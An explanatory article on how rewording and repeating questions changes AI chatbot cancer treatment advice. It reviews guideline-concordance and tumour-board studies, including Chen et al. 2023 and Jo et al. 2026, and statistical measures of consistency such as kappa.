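# How question wording changes AI cancer treatment advice, and why a correct main recommendation can come with wrong details

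## Cancer guidelines, chatbot answers and what consistency means

Large language models are programs that write text in reply to a question or an instruction. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known chatbots of this kind. When asked how to treat a particular cancer, they usually name a treatment, then give drugs, doses, timing, reasons and sometimes references. Since 2023 researchers have been checking such answers against medical guidelines and the decisions of hospital specialists, and some have put the same question in several wordings to see what changes. Often the main treatment stays the same while the details change or are wrong in every version.

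In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found that 22% of US adults use chatbots to get information about treatments, and 34% use them for at least one health reason. Their Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026 covered health in general, so the share asking about cancer must be smaller.

### Guidelines, stage and tumour boards

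A cancer guideline sets out which treatments a panel of specialists recommends for which patients at each step of the disease. The best-known American guidelines come from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of cancer centres, and many chatbot studies judge answers against them. According to NCCN's *About the Guidelines*, 59 panels with more than 1,660 clinicians and researchers maintain them, and they apply to 97% of cancers affecting patients in the United States. Each panel meets once a year and votes on changes if needed. It can also meet in between, when important trial results or drug approvals come out, as NCCN's *The Room Where It Happens* (2025) describes. An answer that was right when a model's training ended can therefore be wrong a year later. Well over 85% of Americans have coverage from insurance plans that use the guidelines.

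One diagnosis can have several acceptable treatments. Two drug combinations may do about equally well in trials, or one may work slightly better but cause worse side effects, and patients differ in what they can tolerate. NCCN panels therefore list options and grade them by evidence and by preference. *Level of Scientific Evidence Underlying the National Comprehensive Cancer Network Clinical Practice Guidelines for Hematologic Malignancies* describes category 1 as high-level evidence with uniform agreement that the treatment is appropriate, and category 2A as the same agreement based on lower-level evidence. The ASCO Post's *NCCN Guidelines to Include Categories of Preference* explains the separate preference grade, which marks some options as "preferred" and others as "other recommended". All the listed options still count as appropriate. *Guideline concordance* means that a recommended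 treatment matches an option in a named guideline. It is a fairly generous test, because two answers can recommend different treatments and both pass.

Cancer treatment depends largely on stage and intent. Stage describes how far the cancer has spread. Intent is whether doctors aim to cure the cancer or, where cure isn't realistic, to control it so that the patient lives longer with fewer symptoms. In colon cancer, for example, a stage I tumour has not grown beyond the bowel wall, and surgery is usually enough. By stage III the cancer has reached nearby lymph nodes. Doctors still aim for a cure, but chemotherapy normally follows surgery to kill cells the surgeon could not see. At stage IV the cancer has reached distant organs such as the liver. Surgeons can still remove all of it in some patients with limited spread, but most patients receive drugs to control it.

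The question "How do you treat colon cancer?" therefore has no single right answer, and a careful question has to include many facts. *Large language model use in clinical oncology* (Carl, Schramm and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a prompt from a breast cancer study by Lukac and colleagues with slots for the patient's age, the stage, two hormone receptors, the HER2 protein, a marker of cell growth, the tumour's grade and any gene mutation. Leaving out any of these details changes the question itself, not just its wording.

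A guideline covers types of patient. For individual patients, many hospitals rely on a tumour board, a meeting at which surgeons, medical oncologists, radiation oncologists, pathologists and radiologists discuss the case and agree a plan. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies, 29 of which compared a language model's recommendations with a real board's decisions. Those decisions can differ from the guideline. A board may spare a frail 84-year-old the chemotherapy that the guideline lists, so a chatbot that recommends it matches the guideline but contradicts the board. One team in the review, Umihanic and colleagues, traced frequent disagreements with the board to prompts that left out the patient's frailty or what the local hospital could offer.

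### One answer, taken apart

Take an invented patient: 60 years old, fit, with stage III colon cancer of the lower-risk kind and none of the genetic features that would bring immunotherapy into play. And take an invented chatbot answer:

> Surgery to remove the affected part of the colon comes first. Six months of FOLFOX chemotherapy with bevacizumab follows, starting within eight weeks of the operation. Chemotherapy is worthwhile because stage III cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes. The MOSAIC trial showed that adding oxaliplatin improves survival.

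The *main recommendation* is surgery first, then chemotherapy. The rest is *supporting detail*: the drug names, the six months, the eight weeks, the meaning of stage III, and the trial and its result. Nearly all of these details are right. FOLFOX is a standard combination that includes oxaliplatin, and the stated result of the MOSAIC trial is correct.

The answer is wrong to include bevacizumab. Doctors use the drug against colon cancer that has spread to distant organs, but trials that added it to chemotherapy after surgery for earlier stages found no benefit, and it can cause bleeding and slow wound healing. A grader who checks only whether the answer chose the right strategy would pass it, even though a patient whose doctor followed it exactly would get an extra drug with these risks and no expected benefit.

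### Why rewording and repetition change the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token it could write next, based on the whole prompt and the answer so far. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The pick is usually a weighted lottery, known as sampling. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the lottery is. If *z* is a token's score and *T* the temperature, the token's probability is

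exp(*z*/*T*) ÷ (the sum of exp(*z*/*T*) over all tokens).

A low *T* concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring option, and a high *T* spreads it more evenly. At zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring option. Some current models accept only the default value, according to Real Python.

Suppose the model has written "After surgery, give chemotherapy for", and the next word is "three" with probability 55% or "six" with probability 45%. (The numbers are made up, but both durations are defensible for this patient.) If you ask the same question a hundred times, about 55 of the answers will be three months and the rest six. This difference between answers to the same question is *run-to-run variation*. Now suppose you reword the question without changing any clinical facts, which is called a *meaning-preserving rewording*, and the probabilities swap to 45% and 55%. The *wording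 effect* is the change beyond run-to-run variation, here ten percentage points. One answer to each wording can't reveal it, because the two answers might well have differed anyway.

At temperature zero, the same small shift would flip every answer from "three" to "six". The choice also affects what follows, because after writing "three" the model is likely to go on to CAPOX, another standard combination with its own doses and supporting trial. A main recommendation such as surgery may have 99% of the probability and stay the same under almost any rewording, but the options for a detail are often closer in probability, so rewording can change it more easily.

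A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines asked one model to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Horace He traced the differences to server load. The number of requests a server handles together changes the order in which it adds up numbers, which slightly changes the rounding and can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. After he rewrote the software to keep that order constant, all 1,000 answers matched.

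How consistently chatbots answer cancer questions depends heavily on the model. In the review by Konzmann and colleagues, one team repeated identical queries about 362 breast cancer patients and found that only 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent, while another got 100% consistency from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on head and neck cases. Only 9 of the 31 studies checked consistency, and only 3 fully reported settings such as temperature. In a 2023 study summarised by Carl and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that the phrasing of a question also affected how many of ChatGPT's recommendations matched the NCCN guidelines and how many were false.

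### Agreement is not correctness

If a chatbot is asked the question about the stage III patient in five different wordings, its answers may or may not agree with one another, and they may or may not be right. All four combinations are possible.

| | Right | Wrong, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | All five recommend surgery, then chemotherapy | All five add bevacizumab |
| **Inconsistent** | Three propose three months of CAPOX and two propose six months of FOLFOX, both acceptable | Three recommend chemotherapy after surgery and two call surgery alone enough |

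Disagreement between the answers over CAPOX and FOLFOX is harmless, although it looks bad. All five answers include bevacizumab by mistake, so their agreement is falsely reassuring, and a reader can't detect the error from the answers alone.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a repeated error self-consistent when a model gives a wrong answer with the same meaning in its top-scoring response and in all of 15 further random samples. They counted these errors in nine open models of different sizes, using trivia and school science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

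The team then tested methods for spotting errors, including one that measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, that method scored 0.88 for one Llama model when the errors varied and 0.46 when the model kept repeating the same error. These are older models and the questions are not medical, so the figures won't carry over to cancer advice. The weakness should, because a method that looks for disagreement can't detect an error the model repeats every time. Asking a second model may help more than trying a sixth wording on the first, since a larger Llama model made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model kept repeating an error.

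*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested consistency in a different way, with newer models and clinical material. Each of ten models produced something to a specification and then judged whether its own output met it. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more of a set of physician-confirmed medical mistakes, even after controlling for general benchmark performance. Ten models is a small sample, and judging one's own work is not the same as answering five wordings of a question consistently. Still, the result suggests that consistency may be a poor stand-in for safety.

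Measuring agreement has a trap of its own, which is that some of it comes free. Say a tumour board and a chatbot each sort 100 patients into "surgery first" and "chemotherapy first", and each puts 80 in the surgery group. They agree on 80 patients: 70 for surgery and 10 for chemotherapy. That sounds good. But two parties who each said "surgery" 80% of the time at random would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of patients. Cohen's kappa asks how much of the remaining room the two actually covered:

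kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance. If both had split the patients 50–50, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. A lung cancer study in the review by Konzmann and colleagues reported 76% agreement with the board and a kappa of 0.59, which implies chance agreement of about 41%. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters, and a researcher can treat each wording of a question as a rater. Both versions measure only agreement, so kappa is 1 even if the answers to all five wordings sort patients into the same wrong groups.

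### Why the details fail more often

A main recommendation is one choice among a handful of categories, and for a common cancer the right one appears in many textbooks and web pages. The full answer, however, may contain twenty separate claims. If each is right 97% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54, so nearly half of all answers would contain at least one error. For 95% of answers to be error-free, each claim would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

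The 54% figure assumes that errors are independent, which is the weak part of the calculation. Claims within an answer are connected, so a model that misreads the stage will probably get the intent, the drugs and the supporting trial wrong too. When errors cluster like this, more answers are free of them. In the extreme case, where all twenty claims are either right or wrong together, 97% of answers are entirely correct and 3% are entirely wrong. If instead no answer contained more than one error, only 40% would be entirely correct. The 54% is therefore an illustration rather than a forecast. However the errors are distributed, the whole answer can't be right more often than its least reliable claim.

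The tumour board studies loosely fit this picture. For head and neck cancer, Konzmann and colleagues report that one model was 92% accurate in distinguishing patients whom doctors could aim to cure from those whom they could not. Agreement on the first treatment ranged from 72% to 96% with newer models. Agreement was 38% for second-line therapy, which follows if the first treatment fails. These numbers come from different studies and models, and second-line treatment is a harder question, so greater detail does not fully explain the drop. It is even harder to judge how much the errors mattered to patients, because only 4 of the 31 studies systematically separated minor disagreements from clinically significant ones. In the rest, a slightly wrong dose could count the same as the wrong treatment.

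## Four ways of asking ChatGPT about 26 cancer diagnoses

*Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Cancer Treatment Information* (Chen, Kann and colleagues, 2023) was one of the earliest tests of how wording affects cancer advice. In March 2023, the researchers gave GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, four versions of a question for each of 26 cancer descriptions, making 104 prompts. Oncologists compared each answer with the NCCN guidelines.

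The descriptions were brief. Eight concerned prostate cancer, five breast cancer, and thirteen lung cancer or one of its two main types. Sixteen described localised disease and five advanced disease, while the other five gave no extent at all. Winstead, in *Can Artificial Intelligence–Driven Chatbots Correctly Answer Questions about Cancer?*, an article for the US National Cancer Institute, gives an example of a finished prompt: "What is the treatment for stage I breast cancer?" The four templates, with dots for the gap, were:

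- "What is a recommended treatment for … according to NCCN?"
- "What is a recommended treatment for …?"
- "How do you treat …?"
- "What is the treatment for …?"

Danielle Bitterman, the radiation oncologist who led the study, told Fox News that the team wrote the questions as a member of the public might ask them. They made no great effort to find prompts that would improve the answers.

The last three templates mean nearly the same thing, although "a recommended treatment" asks for one option among several and "the treatment" suggests that only one exists. The NCCN template is a different question because it names the standard that the oncologists then used to grade the answers.

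### What counted as a correct answer

Three oncologists scored each answer on five points, using the 2021 edition of the guidelines as the standard because the model's training data ended in September 2021. They recorded how many treatments the answer recommended and how many of those agreed with the guidelines. If only some agreed, they recorded how many were entirely correct. They also counted the hallucinated treatments and checked whether any had since been added to the guidelines. The majority score was final, and if all three oncologists disagreed, a fourth who had not seen the answer decided.

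"Hallucinated" here means any treatment that is not part of a recommended treatment for the diagnosis. Most of the examples were real treatments that didn't fit the diagnosis: surgery or radiotherapy aimed at one site when the disease was advanced, targeted drugs, and immunotherapy. The bevacizumab in the invented answer about stage III colon cancer would presumably count. A non-concordant treatment could be a milder error. The example in Harvard Gazette's *Need cancer treatment advice?* is surgery alone for a locally advanced breast cancer, which needs surgery combined with other treatment.

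The rule for concordance was lenient, since an answer did not have to list every option or the best one. None of the five criteria covered an answer's reasons or sources, so an answer could earn full marks while explaining the stage wrongly.

The test was even easier when a question didn't mention how far the cancer had spread, because a treatment that suits any stage had a good chance of passing. That may be why 18 of the 20 answers about cancers of unspecified extent contained only concordant treatments, compared with 35 of 64 for localised disease and 13 of 20 for advanced disease.

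### Right and wrong treatments in the same list

ChatGPT recommended at least one treatment in 102 of its 104 answers, and all 102 included at least one concordant treatment. But 35 of them (34.3%) also included a non-concordant one, and 13 of the 104 answers included a hallucinated one. None of the hallucinated treatments were in the newest guidelines at the time of the study, so they weren't recent additions missing from the 2021 edition.

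ChatGPT's perfect record on "at least one" is less impressive than it sounds, because 99 of its answers listed more than one treatment. Shan Chen, the study's first author, explains in Healio's *Chatbot recommendations often differ from cancer treatment guidelines* (2023) that the chatbot tended to list many options, of which at least one was usually good, and that a patient would find it hard to know which. An answer about prostate cancer that lists surgery, radiotherapy, hormone therapy and chemotherapy is almost certain to include a correct treatment. The oncologists also didn't record which treatment each answer chiefly proposed, so their scores can't be used to work out how often the main recommendation was right, only how often the list included something right.

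Bitterman told Inside Precision Medicine that a patient who wrongly reads that a cure is possible could suffer real distress. Some of the wrong answers suggested newer, more expensive drugs that regulators had not approved for the cancer in question. A patient who reads wrong advice and then hears something different from a doctor may trust the doctor less.

Errors were more common for some cancers than others. Of the 20 answers about breast cancer, two included a non-concordant treatment and one included a hallucinated treatment. Of the 12 answers about small cell lung cancer, seven included a non-concordant treatment and three included a hallucinated treatment.

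The article's text gives 102 answers with a recommendation, but its tables show three of the 104 answers without one, which leaves 101. Chen and colleagues attribute a similar mismatch elsewhere in the tables to majority voting. Using 101 as the base only changes 34.3% to 34.7%.

The other detail matters more. The article's discussion refers to one-third of *treatments* as at least partly non-concordant, and Healio likewise refers to about a third of recommendations, but the oncologists were counting answers. Suppose each of the 102 answers listed four treatments, and each of the 35 flawed answers got one of them wrong. Then a third of the answers would contain an error, but fewer than 9% of the treatments would be wrong. (The four is invented, since the published tables don't give the length of the lists.)

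### How often the four wordings agreed

All four wordings earned the same scores on all five criteria for only 9 of the 26 diagnoses. Most of the disagreement was about concordance. The wordings matched on whether all or only some of the treatments were concordant for just 9 diagnoses, compared with 16 for whether any treatment was hallucinated and 22 for the number of treatments (none, one or several).

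Only three answers recommended no treatment, so they can explain at most three of the 17 mismatches on concordance. For at least 14 diagnoses, one wording produced only acceptable treatments while another produced a list that included a mistake.

For ten of the 26 diagnoses, some wordings produced a hallucinated treatment and others did not. Each of those ten must account for at least one of the 13 hallucinated answers, which leaves at most three, too few for any other diagnosis to have had a hallucinated treatment in all four answers. A person who tried all four wordings would therefore have met a hallucinated treatment for only those ten diagnoses, and for each of them would also have received at least one answer without any.

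GPT-3.5's worst mistakes here were erratic, unlike the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues counted, which a model repeats every time. Comparing GPT-3.5's answers would have exposed a discrepancy in each case, but the patient would still have had to work out which answer to believe.

Two answers can get the same scores and still give different advice, so ChatGPT could have given the same advice all four times for fewer than 9 of the 26 diagnoses.

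### Did naming NCCN help?

Each row of this table covers 26 answers. The last two columns overlap because an answer with a hallucinated treatment should also count as partly non-concordant.

| Template | No recommendation | All treatments concordant | Some non-concordant | Any hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is a recommended treatment for … according to NCCN?" | 2 | 19 | 5 | 1 |
| "What is a recommended treatment for …?" | 0 | 15 | 11 | 3 |
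| "How do you treat …?" | 0 | 15 | 11 | 3 |
| "What is the treatment for …?" | 1 | 17 | 8 | 6 |

The template that named NCCN had the fewest errors of both kinds. It also produced two of the three answers that recommended nothing, and the only two answers that recommended exactly one treatment. Shorter lists have less room for mistakes, so naming NCCN may have shortened the answers rather than improved the choice of treatments. Which template was worst depends on which error you count. "What is the treatment for …?" produced fewer mixed lists than the two templates above it in the table, but twice as many answers with a hallucinated treatment.

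On its own, the gap between 5 and 11 is weak evidence that the wording made a difference. If it made none, a gap at least this large would turn up about 13% of the time with 26 answers per template, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation. For hallucinated treatments, where the widest gap is 1 against 6, the figure is about 10%. Researchers usually want it below 5% before they treat a difference as more than luck.

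That calculation ignores something useful, which is that the same 26 diagnoses appear under every template. A paired test would take advantage of this. It looks only at the diagnoses where one template produced a mixed list and the other did not, and asks whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. The published totals don't settle how many such diagnoses there were, but they do set limits:

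- If the five diagnoses that went wrong with NCCN in the question were all among the eleven that went wrong without it, six diagnoses changed, all in the same direction. The probability of a split that lopsided is 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03.
- If none of the five were among the eleven, sixteen diagnoses changed, eleven one way and five the other. The probability is then about 0.21.

The scores for each diagnosis would be enough to decide between these. The team posted its prompts, answers and scores on GitHub, according to its preprint, *The utility of ChatGPT for cancer treatment information* (Chen, Kann and colleagues, 2023). Even 0.03 would be fairly weak evidence, though, because this pair has the widest gap of the six pairs that four templates can form.

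The wording could still easily have had an important effect. With so few answers, the data are compatible with anything from no difference to a drop of about 47 percentage points in the rate of mixed lists when the question names NCCN.

### One answer to each prompt

The 104 prompts produced 104 scored answers, and neither the preprint nor the journal article mentions putting any prompt to the chatbot twice. The differences between templates therefore include both the effect of wording and run-to-run variation, which cannot be separated. Adding more diagnoses would not have fixed this more basic problem.

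Chen and colleagues found that recommendations varied across four prompts and concluded that they "varied based on how the question was posed", but the recommendations might have varied as much across four copies of one prompt. The four wordings received matching scores for 35% of the diagnoses, close to the 32% consistency for identical breast cancer queries in the review by Konzmann and colleagues. The tasks differ too much for a proper comparison, but the similarity is a reason to be cautious about attributing the variation to wording.

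The temperature setting would be useful to know, but neither the preprint nor the journal article gives it in the main text. The two versions differ on how the team sent prompts to the model. According to the preprint, the team used OpenAI's programming interface, where a user can choose the temperature, but according to the journal article, they used the ChatGPT interface, where an ordinary user can't.

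### The 61.9% that was not ChatGPT's score

Some of the variation may have come from the graders. Each of the 104 answers received five scores, and all three oncologists agreed on 322 of the 520 scores (61.9%). They mostly disagreed when an answer was unclear, for instance when it listed several treatments without specifying which ones to combine. They may also have interpreted the guidelines differently. Because of this disagreement, two nearly identical answers could receive different majority scores, which would make the four wordings look less consistent than they were.

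Several news outlets mistook this figure for a result about the chatbot. Fox News reported that ChatGPT "scored an underwhelming 61.9%". CURE, a magazine for cancer patients, reported that the experts agreed with ChatGPT's results on 322 of 520 scores. Allegretto made the reverse mistake in *Are ChatGPT cancer treatment recommendations trustworthy?*, which opens by saying that over three-fifths of the recommended treatments were at least partly non-concordant, but gives the figure correctly further down.

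The press release from Brigham and Women's Hospital referred to "complete agreement in scoring" in 62 percent of cases. The Harvard Gazette's version dropped the words "in scoring", and without them most readers would assume that ChatGPT had agreed with the guidelines.

The study's closest measure to an overall score for the chatbot is the share of answers that contained only concordant treatments, which was 66 of 104, or 63.5%. By that measure, Fox News gave its readers roughly the right impression although it used the wrong number, while Allegretto's opening nearly doubled the error rate.

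### Three breast cancer cases, asked repeatedly

A smaller study did repeat its prompts. Tang, Han and Wu (2024), in *Large Language Models Fail to Reproduce Level I Recommendations for Breast Radiotherapy*, wrote three cases in which strong trial evidence supports one answer. All three women had already had surgery for a small, hormone-sensitive tumour, and the question was what radiotherapy should follow.

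The first woman was 40, and surgeons had removed only the lump. She needed radiotherapy to the whole breast plus a "boost", an extra dose to the area where the tumour had been. The second was also 40, but she had lost the whole breast and had cancer in five lymph nodes, so she needed radiotherapy to the nodes in that region. The third was 80, had lost the whole breast and had no cancer in her lymph nodes, so she needed no radiotherapy.

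The team asked each model about each case four or five times, starting a new chat every time. GPT-3.5 gave one fully correct answer out of four on the first case and none on the others. GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were right every time about the two younger women, but none of them gave a fully accurate answer about the 80-year-old. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini got the main recommendation for her wrong all five times.

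Tang and colleagues then reworded the questions. These are GPT-4's results for the 80-year-old, with five answers to each wording:

| Wording | Accurate | Partly accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Asks for the "specific kind of treatment" | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Asks what NCCN category I would recommend | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| True or false | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Even with so few answers, chance alone would produce a gap as large as five out of five against none out of five only about 0.8% of the time, by the same test as before. Because the team repeated each prompt, this looks like an effect of the wording, although only for one patient and one model. The zero probably slightly understates GPT-4's accuracy, because in another part of the experiment it answered this case correctly twice before the team had tried its special prompting.

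The successful wording also changes the request itself, because it directs the model to the recommendations with the best evidence. This did not help GPT-3.5. The team tried two new wordings of this case on the older model, one of which named NCCN category 1, and all six answers still recommended radiotherapy.

In the first case, GPT-3.5 mostly got a detail wrong. Of its ten answers to reworded questions, one was fully right and nine were partly right. The typical answer recommended radiotherapy to the whole breast but left out the boost, made it optional or called it unnecessary. One of the wordings mentioned boost radiation, which gives away part of the answer. In the second case, GPT-3.5 answered true-or-false and yes-or-no questions about treating the lymph nodes correctly eight times and incorrectly seven times, about the same as guessing.

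Another technique worked better. The team first asked GPT-3.5 what would lead it to recommend the correct treatment, then described the patient. In the first case, four of five answers were correct. But the person asking has to know the correct treatment already, as Tang and colleagues point out, so a patient could hardly use it.

Naming a guideline sometimes helps, and supplying more context might help more, but those results are also uneven. *Precision Oncology in Non-small Cell Lung Cancer*, a 2025 test with 12 questions, found that GPT-4 agreed completely with NCCN on 5 by default and on 11 when the prompt gave it context. Konzmann and colleagues report a much smaller gain for a tool that gave Claude 2 explicit NCCN context. The tool was 89% accurate, compared with 86% for Claude 2 alone.

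### Newer models and the habit of treating

Newer generations have replaced all the models used in these studies, so the error rates describe the models of 2023 and 2024. By autumn 2024, GPT-4o mini was the most accessible free model, according to Tang and colleagues. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, planned to begin automatic upgrades in November 2024 from the exact version of GPT-3.5 that Chen and colleagues had tested.

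Tang and colleagues' own study showed the first sign of improvement. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason at length before answering, were right about all three women. They also kept the same answer about the 80-year-old when the team challenged it.

But three cases are very few, and real patients proved harder. *Comparative Performance of AI Models in Determining Radiation Therapy Plan*, a 2025 conference poster by Dvorak, Kelly and Dvorak, tested four models on the histories of 100 consecutive breast cancer patients after surgery. The doctors had used the NCCN guidelines to sort the patients into those who required radiotherapy (59), those for whom it was optional (33) and those who should not have it (8). OpenAI's o1 matched this sorting for 63 patients and the other three models for between 62 and 72, compared with the 59 matches that would come from answering "radiotherapy required"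 for everyone.

The models recommended radiotherapy for 92% to 100% of the patients who needed it. In most of their mistakes, they recommended it for someone who did not need it, as with the 80-year-old. Where radiotherapy was optional, Grok 3 recommended it for 58% of patients, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 82%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash for all of them.

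## Asking the same question again in liver, pancreatic and gastrointestinal cancer

Chen and colleagues asked ChatGPT each question only once, so they could not measure how much its answers varied from run to run. Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, using the cases of 107 patients and four chatbots: GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

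A tumour board at CHA Bundang Medical Center in South Korea had discussed all the patients over a year. Seventy-one had cancer of the bile ducts or gallbladder, 33 had pancreatic cancer, and three had a tumour where the bile and pancreatic ducts open into the gut. The researchers turned the documents prepared before each meeting into a standard summary of the patient's age, sex, scans, biopsy results and blood tests, leaving out the board's decision. They don't say whether the summaries included the patient's general fitness, which the specialists on the board presumably knew.

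Each chatbot had to choose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy, monitoring without treatment, and further tests, and briefly explain its choice. The team gave each chatbot every summary four times, each time in a new session with memory and web browsing switched off. They used the ordinary consumer apps at their default temperature.

If a plan had several steps, the study counted only the first, so it recorded chemotherapy to shrink a tumour before an operation as chemotherapy. It did not count a different drug or a longer course on the second attempt as a change. Every change in this study is therefore a change in the main recommendation, for instance from surgery first to chemotherapy first.

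### How often the treatment changed

| Model | Later answers that differed from the first | Agreement between any two answers | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 87.1% | 0.737 |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 74.5% | 0.535 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0% | 74.0% | 0.572 |
| GPT-4o | 30.2% | 67.8% | 0.430 |

When asked the same question again, even the most consistent chatbot recommended a different treatment about one time in eight, and GPT-4o did so three times in ten. Rewording a question would have to change the answer more often than this to show that wording has an effect.

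Comparing each later answer with the first makes the result depend on the order of the answers. Suppose a chatbot recommends surgery once and chemotherapy three times. If surgery comes first, all three later answers count as changes, but if it comes last, only one does. Jo and colleagues therefore also compared all six possible pairs of answers, which gives the same result in any order, and calculated Fleiss' kappa with the four runs as the raters.

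GPT-5.2 and Claude repeated their own answers almost equally often, but Claude has the higher kappa. The published figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 39% agreement for Claude and 45% for GPT-5.2. Claude must have spread its answers more evenly over the five options, which makes chance agreement less likely.

Sampling probably explains much of the variation. In 41 of the 107 patients, the tumour was "borderline resectable", meaning that a surgeon might not be able to remove all of it because of its position against major blood vessels. For such a patient, starting with surgery and starting with chemotherapy can be almost equally good options.

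The apps may have added some variation. OpenAI's software routed each question to either a faster or a more deliberate version of GPT-5.2 without showing the user which. The team also tested each chatbot over several weeks, so an unannounced update could have come between two runs. The figures therefore describe the apps as well as the models inside them, though patients and doctors who use these apps face the same uncertainty.

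### Steady answers and matching answers

Gemini 3 Pro, the most stable chatbot, was apparently less accurate than GPT-4o, the least stable. On the first answer, Gemini 3 Pro matched the board for 72 patients (67.3%) and GPT-4o for 78 (72.9%).

However, the gap is only six patients. If the two chatbots were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 37% of the time. A paired test would bring that figure below 5% only if GPT-4o matched the board for every patient for whom Gemini did, which is hard to believe given how often GPT-4o's answers changed when the question was repeated.

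The other three rounds of answers reverse the order:

| Model | First answer matched the board | Average over four answers | Most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 64.3% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.2% | 62.9% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.3% | 72.4% | 74.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6% | 59.3% | 66.3% |

GPT-4o did best in its first round and averaged about 61% over the next three. Claude's first round was unusually poor. A researcher who asked only once, as most in this field have done, would have ranked Gemini third of four and put Claude 24 points behind GPT-4o. Over all four rounds, the gap between Claude and GPT-4o is five points. Gemini has the highest average, but its lead may also be partly luck, since it comes from the same 107 patients.

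These percentages also overstate how well the chatbots did, because the board chose chemotherapy for 77 of the 107 patients. A program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have matched the board in 72.0% of cases, which is about as good as Gemini's average and better than the first answers of every chatbot except GPT-4o. Its answers would also be perfectly consistent when the question was repeated, but wrong for all 25 patients for whom the board chose surgery.

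Cohen's kappa corrects for this, so the one-word program would score 0. The chatbots' first answers scored between 0.115 (Claude) and 0.434 (GPT-4o). All four chatbots were worse at identifying patients for surgery than patients for chemotherapy. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed patients and false alarms, they scored 0.40 to 0.52 for surgery and 0.62 to 0.84 for chemotherapy.

So stability and agreement with the board should be measured separately. Gemini had a single most common answer for 102 of the 107 patients, and for 26 of them that answer differed from the board's. Consulting more chatbots wouldn't always have helped either, because for 17 patients all four chatbots' first answers differed from the board's decision.

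Some of these mismatches may not be mistakes. None of the 17 patients had a tumour that was clearly impossible to remove. The mismatches were more common in pancreatic cancer, in patients whose cancer had returned or who were already on treatment, and in the few cases where the board itself had little agreement. The study also recorded a disagreement when the board chose surgery and a chatbot proposed chemotherapy followed by surgery, although both plans included removing the tumour.

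### Repeating the question with the guidelines supplied

A chatbot might advise more consistently if it could consult the guidelines. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 Thinking the relevant documents and turned off web access. They asked it what should happen next for 30 patients at a German hospital who had undergone surgery for pancreatic, stomach or bowel cancer, ten of each.

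The team asked about each patient under German, European and American guidelines, and ran each of the 90 combinations of patient and guideline on three different days. All three runs agreed for 61 of the 90 (67.8%). Agreement was more common in pancreatic cancer than in bowel cancer. Krollmann and colleagues suggest this is because the guidelines recommend chemotherapy for most patients after pancreatic surgery, while the advice after bowel surgery depends on several tumour features and sometimes allows either chemotherapy or monitoring. Some of the inconsistency in bowel cancer could therefore be harmless switching between two acceptable options.

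The researchers graded the main recommendation separately from the details. An answer with the right strategy but the wrong class of drugs, duration or order of treatment had a "minor deviation", and an answer with the wrong strategy had a "major" one. Under the German guidelines, 67 of the 90 individual answers had the right strategy and details, 9 had a minor deviation and 14 had a major one. Major errors outnumbered minor ones, unlike the usual pattern of a sound main recommendation with faulty details. Deciding whether to give any treatment after surgery was often difficult.

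The real tumour board fully followed the German guidelines for 21 of the 30 patients. ChatGPT also fully followed them for 21 patients, if the most common of its three answers counts as its decision. Both fully followed the guidelines for 17 of the patients.

### Does a majority vote help?

In the German study, asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer did not improve concordance. Of the individual answers, 74% were fully concordant, compared with 70% of the majority decisions, a difference of about one patient.

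In the Korean study, the most frequent answer matched the board 2 to 7 percentage points more often than the average single answer. But Jo and colleagues left out patients whose four answers included no single most frequent one, between 5 and 10 for each chatbot. If those patients count as failures, the gain disappears for GPT-5.2 and Gemini and shrinks to about one point for the other two. If a coin toss settles each tie, the gain is at most one to six points, depending on the chatbot.

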